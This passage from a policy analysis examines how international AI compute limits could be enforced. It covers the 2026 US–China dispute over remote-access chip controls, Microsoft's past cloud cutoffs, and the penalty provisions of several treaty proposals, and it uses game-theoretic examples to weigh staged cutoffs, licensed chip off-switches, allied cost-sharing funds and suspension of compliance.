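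### China's response

The rule seemed to break an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, under which the US held off on new technology controls and China kept exporting critical minerals. China protested the next day. A Chinese official called the measure "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Deccan Chronicle, *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit*, 2026). The commerce ministry asked for talks and said that China would take countermeasures "if the US persists" (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

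Beijing had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 November. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new. American officials were preparing for a response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Both spoke warmly of relations between their countries but did not settle the chip dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of more cooperation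 on AI.

On 24 November, three days before the deadline, China extended the suspension into January. On the same day the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, and six related firms. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Malaysia helped to carry out the American cutoff within about a day, although its own industry stood to lose from the wider policy. Its trade ministry told its investment agency to warn data centres against hosting or serving any of the seven companies.

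### Whose threat worked?

China may have backed down. It had threatened countermeasures, but after the United States went ahead, it extended a concession. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave some support to this reading when she said, as China Money Network reported, that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls." If Beijing feared that retaliation would bring harsher controls, the American threat worked.

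But China's threat may have worked too. The threat was conditional on the United States persisting, and the rule lets officials decide licence applications case by case. Washington could therefore keep the rule but enforce it leniently to protect its supply of minerals. No existing data centre needs a licence until 17 February, more than a month after the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January, so the two governments will have to renegotiate or extend the truce before the rule takes full effect.

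A third possibility is that neither threat has been tested yet. According to The Straits Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" while American agencies decided what they wanted, and that its response would depend on how much Chinese companies suffered. China loses little by extending the suspension for some weeks, and it can restore the ban later. We would expect the same restraint in November whether China had given in, had already won a promise of gentle enforcement, or was waiting.

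Domestic politics makes the timing even harder to interpret. The rule came out shortly after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Both events strengthened officials and members of Congress who already wanted tighter controls. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that a bill to control remote access had already passed the House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had pressed Commerce for months to act.

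The Commerce Department does not seem to have wanted the rule. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying this showed that Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end". But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described Commerce as already completing such a rule, which could help it answer its critics.

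In the signalling models, a government that imposes a measure that harms its own interests just before a summit shows something about its resolve. Here the measure may have shown more about the Treasury's resolve than the president's. Trump soon lobbied Nvidia to bring Huang back. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official quoted in The Straits Times, said the Chinese would take this as a sign that Trump believed in selling them technology. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the best way to weaken the rule was to stay on good terms with Trump.

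Xi also had domestic reasons for restraint. He faces a party leadership congress in 2027 and was still purging senior officials, so calm relations with Washington were useful to him whatever he thought of the rule. Wilder thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, though it may have announced it early to send Trump a message. Better evidence will come after 17 February, when the United States must grant or refuse licences and China can see what its companies have lost.

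### When Microsoft cut off its customers

Cloud companies have also cut off customers without a public order. The best-known recent cases involved Microsoft, and none of them concerned AI training.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 percent owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara, so Microsoft was apparently acting on its own reading of European law. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, about eight days after suspending them.

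Nayara quickly regained service without changing its ownership or its trade in Russian oil, which illustrates a weakness of cloud cutoffs. A provider that can restore service with a few commands will face pressure to do so from courts, governments and other customers, and it can't justify a delay by saying that factories need time.

Microsoft's cutoff of an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, lasted longer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and employees and investors were already pressing the company over its work for Israel. Microsoft opened a review and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It kept its other contracts with Israel, including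 those for cybersecurity, and there has been no public sign that it restored the disabled services.

The decision was Microsoft's, and it shows that a cloud cutoff can be narrow and that a provider can be slow to discover a violation. Microsoft began its review only after journalists had described the surveillance. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the content of the unit's data, because of its privacy commitments to customers. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August report, well before the cutoff. A laboratory that expected a suspension could likewise copy its half-trained model to another provider first. To prevent this under a compute agreement, inspectors would have to tell the provider about a violation before the customer learned that they had found it.

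It is less clear who made the decision in the case of the International Criminal Court. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan's account no longer had access to its services. The account apparently stayed closed, but Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court and did not say plainly whether it or the court had disconnected him.

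It hardly mattered to other customers who was right, because an official in The Hague had lost his email after an American president sanctioned him. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein and Denmark's digital ministry were also moving from Microsoft's software to open-source alternatives, and the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for cloud services that rated bidders partly on their independence from foreign control. Microsoft had tried to reassure Europeans in April by promising to challenge any government order to suspend their services in court.

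These moves are small compared with the market. Synergy Research, a firm that tracks cloud spending, estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15 percent of their home market and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent. Most customers stayed despite the worry. A European AI company would find it harder to leave than the court did, because tens of thousands of AI chips are much harder to replace than email and word processing. A provider that cut off one violator would probably keep most of its AI customers for a few years and lose more of them as alternatives grew.

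Large customers can also protect themselves by contract. The Guardian and its partners reported in October 2025 that Israel's 2021 cloud agreement with Google and Amazon bars the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their terms of service. A government that planned to train a forbidden model on rented chips would want the same clause. A compute agreement would need to override such contracts, or a provider that enforced the rules could owe damages to the violator.

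### Cutting off a customer that is also an investment

Nayara and Unit 8200 brought Microsoft a tiny share of its revenue. Cloud companies have closer financial ties to the laboratories most able to break a limit on training. Some of the companies that rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic also own parts of them.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of it, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the $625 billion in signed commercial contracts that Microsoft had still to fulfil. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. In April 2026, Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic,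 said it would invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Google also rents chips to Anthropic and owned about 14 percent of it in early 2025. New funding rounds keep changing these percentages, but the sums have mostly grown.

If a suspension halved OpenAI's value, Microsoft would lose about $68 billion on a stake of that size, fifteen times what Nvidia wrote off on the H20. It would lose this even if it rented out every idle chip the next day. A chip shortage would therefore protect Microsoft only from the lost rent, while it protects a chip seller from most of the harm. Microsoft's shareholders might also ask how it would replace hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts.

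A provider that acted alone might also achieve little, because OpenAI rents from several companies and could move some of its work to the others. Each provider would therefore prefer that another one took the loss. If they agreed to suspend a customer together, they could face an antitrust suit. A government order to all of them would solve both problems. No provider would lose the customer to a competitor, and each would risk much larger losses by defying the order than by obeying it. The doubt would then be whether the government would carry out its threat, since it would have to accept a fall in the value of some of the country's largest companies.

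A provider's stake in a laboratory makes its threat to cut off computing less believable, but it helps enforcement by making the provider's promise to spare a compliant laboratory more believable. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all build their own AI models, so a laboratory might suspect them of using a safety rule as a pretext to get rid of a competitor. A provider that owns a large part of the laboratory has less reason to do that.

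A cloud company would therefore be unlikely to close a major developer's whole account unless a government made it. It might more plausibly refuse to provide one very large training cluster while continuing to run the developer's existing models for paying customers. The developer would keep most of its revenue and the provider most of the value of its investment, so both could tolerate the penalty for longer. But the developer would also keep a lot of computing power, and the provider would need a way to check that the developer wasn't using it to finish the forbidden training run.

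## Enforcement in proposed AI agreements

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist, published "After Detection—What?" in Foreign Affairs. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and their scientists had worked extensively on detecting secret explosions. Iklé pointed out that a government tempted to cheat would also want to know what would happen after detection. He had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He considered four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that put that country where it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

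Iklé also saw that responding to a violation can harm the injured country further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes him as saying that deterring violators takes a "double sacrifice", because the country must bear an economic burden and risk a new arms competition.

Better inspection can only partly make up for an enforcer that is unlikely to act. In the earlier example, the target complied if it thought a cutoff was more than 28 percent likely. That likelihood is the chance that inspectors find the violation multiplied by the chance that the enforcer then acts. If inspectors always find the violation, the target has to believe the enforcer would act more than 28 percent of the time, and if they find it half the time, more than 56 percent. If the target thinks the enforcer would act in only one case out of four, even perfect inspection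 won't deter it.

### What five proposals would do after detection

Most recent work on AI agreements focuses on detection. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which states can assess each other's compliance. It concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. It treats enforcement as one of the choices that determine what needs verifying, but none of its three main findings concerns the response to a violation.

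In the same month, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features inside chips to interviews with staff. Some of these tools could also stop a chip from working. Baker and colleagues want governments to be careful with them, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They worry more about abuse of power than about the harm an enforcer does to itself.

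They suggest verifying how foreign buyers use American chips, which would help an enforcer. American officials could then replace bans on whole countries with conditions on use, and American companies could sell more. Washington would again have sales it could threaten to cut off.

A June 2025 paper on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposes building the rules into the hardware. Secure components beside each AI chip could report what the chip does and leave the response to governments, or they could block any work that breaks a jointly signed set of rules. If they block it, a forbidden training run never starts, so nobody has to punish it, and the same chips can keep serving hospitals and banks. But governments would still need a response to a state that removed the components or made chips without them, and in the paper's model of two rival blocs, discussed earlier, that response is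 a race.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed provisions on punishment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt superintelligence development. Their draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit some existing models already exceed, and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

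Under the draft, a member that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, an Executive Council can take it up. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

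Any member can also take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, but only on credible evidence and as a last resort. It must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions and visa bans, except in emergencies. It must also announce what would make it stop, and stop when that happens, so the penalty is conditional and comes with a written assurance. The other members promise not to retaliate.

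Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement as a whole would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but their articles on disputes and Protective Actions do not cover what sanctions would cost the country imposing them, or who would compensate it. The promise not to retaliate would remove one of those costs if states kept it, but a government that had just lost its data centres to an air strike probably wouldn't keep it.

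*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, including those by Harack, Baker, Scher and their colleagues. Seven of the eight provide for on-site inspectors. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement, although suspending cloud accounts is the fastest cutoff available today. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the same gap in their own work, which ends at detection. They write that the response "is not specified".

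| Proposal | Who responds to a violation | With what | The punisher's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Main findings name nobody | Main findings cover verification only | Not among the main findings |
| Baker and colleagues | Several parties jointly | Verification tools that can also stop chips | Main concern is abuse |
| Flexible hardware paper | The hardware, or governments | Refusal to run forbidden work; otherwise a race | Counted as a shared risk of catastrophe |
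| Scher and colleagues | The Council, or any member alone | Loss of hardware, sanctions, sabotage, force | Not weighed in the enforcement articles |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Left open | Left open | Commercial costs not assessed |

None of the five proposals includes a detailed way to reduce the harm that enforcement does to the enforcer. Four designs might reduce it, and some of the proposals already contain parts of these designs.

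### Splitting the penalty into small steps

An enforcer may be willing to impose a penalty in stages that it would never impose all at once. The impatient enforcer in the earlier example valued restored compliance at 23.3 but would lose 40 from a one-year cutoff, so it would let the violation pass. The cutoff could instead be split into eight steps of about six and a half weeks, with the enforcer losing 5 in each step and deliveries resuming as soon as the target complies.

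After seven steps, the enforcer can't recover the 35 it has lost, but it needs to lose only 5 more to gain 23.3, so it will take the eighth and last step. The target can foresee this, and since it would comply after the eighth step anyway, it does better to comply before it. The seventh step is then enough to bring compliance, so the enforcer will accept a loss of 5 for that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so the target should comply before the cutoff begins. The legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk showed in 1996 that a lawsuit can likewise be a credible threat even if it would cost the plaintiff more than it could win, because the plaintiff pays for it in stages.

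Reasoning backward from the last step made the threat in the ten-year agreement not credible, but here the enforcer gains more from the last step than it loses. This result depends on both sides believing that a full year without chips would make the target comply.

Real governments may not reason that far ahead, but the steps can still help. If the target has a 30 percent chance of giving in after each step, the enforcer loses about 16 on average instead of 40, and has only a 6 percent chance of taking all eight steps without success. With these numbers, each further step is worth taking if it has at least a 21 percent chance of success.

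The main objection to small steps is that they give the target time. A laboratory that needed 100 days for a forbidden run would finish it during the third step, after which no penalty could restore compliance. Six weeks without new chips also barely hurts a state that owns its data centres. And a target that sees the enforcer accept a loss of only 5 learns little about whether it would accept a loss of 40.

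Small cuts in access to compute suit minor offences, such as making a late declaration or locking inspectors out of a data centre, which are likely to come before a major one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in its own right. An enforcer could then take several steps towards a full cutoff before a forbidden training run began. Cloud cutoffs suit this approach better than chip embargoes because they are easier to impose in stages.

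### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

The authority that renews licences for the off-switches described earlier could punish a violation by letting the licences expire. Snapback similarly reversed the default for sanctions on Iran, but licences would also affect chips the target already owns. The supplier would lose less than under an export ban because the buyer has already paid for those chips, although future sales might suffer.

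Companies hurt by retaliation could still press the authority to renew a violator's licence. It therefore matters how many governments have to sign. Suppose three governments hold keys, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing to sign for a violator:

| Rule | Chance that a violator's chips stop |
|---|---|
| Renewal needs all three signatures | 49% |
| Renewal needs two signatures | 10% |
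| Stopping the chips needs all three to agree | Less than 1% |

Only the first rule raises the chance above the 28 percent needed to deter the target. The last rule, a strict version of what Baker and colleagues recommend, protects states from abuse but makes the threat almost useless in this example.

The first rule has a problem too, because refusals made for bad reasons also add up. If each government had a 15 percent chance of refusing to sign for a target that had complied, that target's chips would stop 39 percent of the time. Breaking the rules would raise that risk by only 10 percentage points, which isn't enough to deter the target.

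A more basic objection is that states would refuse to buy such chips. Beijing was wary even of the H20, so it is unlikely to accept a chip with an off-switch that foreigners openly control. The governments most likely to refuse are those that want to be able to break the rules. Licensed chips might then end up only in countries that would have complied anyway, while other countries spent more on making their own.

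A mutual arrangement would address some of this. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. They also mention locks that need approval from several parties, and placing important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. They discuss these measures as ways to discourage withdrawal from the treaty, but include none of them in the draft.

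It would be hard to persuade the US government to accept a mutual switch, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and would have the most to lose. Governments would also be tempted to use the switch as a weapon at the start of a war, and it would be a target for hackers at any time. By the estimate given earlier, enough of these chips would not be in use until the early 2030s at the earliest.

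### Sharing the cost among allies

A cutoff may benefit a coalition as a whole but leave the member that has to carry it out worse off. Suppose four allies would each gain 15 from enforcing the rule. The cutoff costs them 40 in total, with 28 falling on the country whose firm makes the machines and 4 on each of the others. The coalition would gain 20 overall, but the supplier country would lose 13, so it refuses. If each of the other three pays it 6, all four bear a cost of 10 and come out 5 ahead.

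Each ally would still prefer the others to pay. If one drops out, the other two can pay 9 each and still gain a little. If two drop out, the last would have to pay 18 on top of its own loss of 4, which is more than enforcement is worth to it, so the coalition would fail.

Compensation promised for later can come too late, as it did for American farmers in 1980, so allies would do better to pay into a fund before any violation to compensate countries that lose trade by enforcing the rules. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Council's members finance the coalition's regular budget, and an appendix suggests that governments might compensate owners who hand over their chips. Such a fund would be a modest addition to these provisions.

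The target can also choose where to retaliate. If the fund covers lost sales of lithography machines, the target can withhold magnets from carmakers in another member country. A fund large enough to cover every loss would make the threat more believable, but it would give a target that complies less assurance that it won't be cut off anyway. The fund also can't replace the leverage that the enforcing countries lose when the target builds its own supply.

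### Suspending one's own compliance

If one state breaks the limit on training, the others could stop observing it too. This is the third of Iklé's four consequences, and it puts the injured country where it would have been without the agreement. Similarly, the World Trade Organization can allow a country to withdraw trade concessions equal in value to those it has lost.

A government that found the limit burdensome would gain by suspending it, so the threat is easy to believe. The threat also meets Farrell and Maskin's condition that the punisher should do at least as well while punishing as in normal times. Suspending the limit requires no embargo, and companies at home would probably welcome it.

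Suspending the agreement to punish a violation could bring about what the agreement was supposed to prevent. Suppose the enforcer values resuming training at 20, because it would keep up with the violator, and values avoiding a catastrophe at 5,000. If it thinks a second racer adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, the expected loss from resuming is 50, so it holds back. If it thinks the added risk is 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is 5, so it goes ahead. The threat is therefore most believable from governments that take the danger least seriously. A state that never liked the limit could also use another state's small violation as an excuse to abandon it.

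Arms control shows that withdrawing from an agreement can fail to enforce it. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with no end date to give up a whole class of missiles. The United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer observe the limits either. Withdrawal freed the United States from a one-sided restriction but did not bring Russia back into compliance.

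States could make suspension less dangerous by keeping it proportionate to the violation. If a violator exceeded the limit by a fifth, the others could raise their own limit by a fifth until the violation stopped. They could also suspend a different obligation, such as sharing technical information. But a higher limit is still riskier than the original one, and the governments might not agree on how large the violation was. Suspending inspections would be worse, since each side would know less about the other's activities when it most needed that information.

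### A small state

Cutting off a small state with no important exports would do the enforcer little harm, so the threat is easy to believe. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be able to bring other countries into the agreement or suppress their AI development.

Time is a bigger problem. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, less than the five days the accused state has to explain itself. With 1,000 chips it would take a month, and stopping chip deliveries would not interrupt either run.

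Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. Even 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach it, which leaves time for a response. However, states could legally train much larger models than under a lower limit.

Small violations are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres with about 10,000 or more H100s, because their cooling equipment stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a facility with 100 fits into a shipping container. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. As less computing is needed, more states and private groups could break the rules, and the enforcer would have to watch and threaten all of them.

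A small state may also have a powerful protector. If China objected to a cutoff of one of its partners, the enforcer would face much the same retaliation as if it had cut off China.

### A rival great power

No third party is in a good position to punish the United States or China. Both can veto any measure in the UN Security Council. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the two countries are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Either could therefore block a finding against itself, since the article on disputes does not require an accused member to abstain. It could also block a challenge inspection of its own data centres.

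In theory, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could cut off the United States' access to compute, because American companies depend on their factories and machines. But doing so would harm them enormously, since their chip firms sell largely to American customers or use American technology, and their governments rely on American military protection. Against China, they would need American support, and the Netherlands has already backed down once in a dispute over a single chipmaker.

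The United States and China would therefore have to police each other. Each can seriously damage the other, as the events of 2025 showed, although US leverage over chips is shrinking. Neither could wait long before responding to a violation. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

The remaining options are mutual shut-off, which neither government seems ready to accept, and suspending one's own compliance, which is a believable but dangerous threat. Scher and colleagues' draft also allows sabotage and air strikes as a last resort. Their recent examples of such force are all attacks on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An attack on Chinese or American data centres could start a nuclear war, so the doubts about threats to cut off compute would apply much more strongly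 to a threat of attack.

### The enforcer's own firms

Governments have the most power over companies in their own territory. They can send inspectors, revoke permits, impose fines and prosecute executives without foreign retaliation. A fine also does less damage than an embargo, because it moves money to the treasury instead of stopping trade. Scher and colleagues' draft relies on domestic enforcement by requiring each member to prevent violations within its borders and set penalties that deter its own researchers.

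Governments may still be unwilling to use this power. A heavy penalty on a leading AI company could wipe out much of its investors' wealth and drive its customers to a foreign rival. Baker and colleagues report that American lobbyists apparently reversed a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would give China the lead. They also report that China moved away from stricter proposals because of similar fears. A government could sincerely support the agreement and still overlook a violation by its most successful company.

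Other members would then have to decide whether the company or its government was the violator. If they could see that the government punished its own firms, they would have less reason to threaten a cutoff. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Published fines and court cases would help, but a government could also stage a mild prosecution to satisfy foreign inspectors.

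### The guardrails agreed in Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments have taken only a first step toward any such agreement. In September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also discussed superintelligence without defining it.

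Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the clearest description of what Trump and Xi agreed. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human. He also mentioned other safeguards, but the report describes no inspections and no penalty for a violation. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

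Stronger terms seem unlikely soon. At the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead over China.

Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with a declaration by the two leaders and a secure channel between officials. Limits on training come only in the third stage, along with tests of ways to verify them. The September and November understandings fit the early part of the plan, although nothing suggests that either government is following it.

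The rule on military decisions would also be difficult to enforce, even if the two governments added a penalty. Harack and colleagues consider AI-enabled weapons the hardest area to verify, and see only limited prospects for doing so even after five years of serious work. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but would have trouble proving that an officer had made a decision and not just approved what a machine proposed. Both governments may observe the rule without any threat because each has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, whereas a limit on training would require them to give up something they want.
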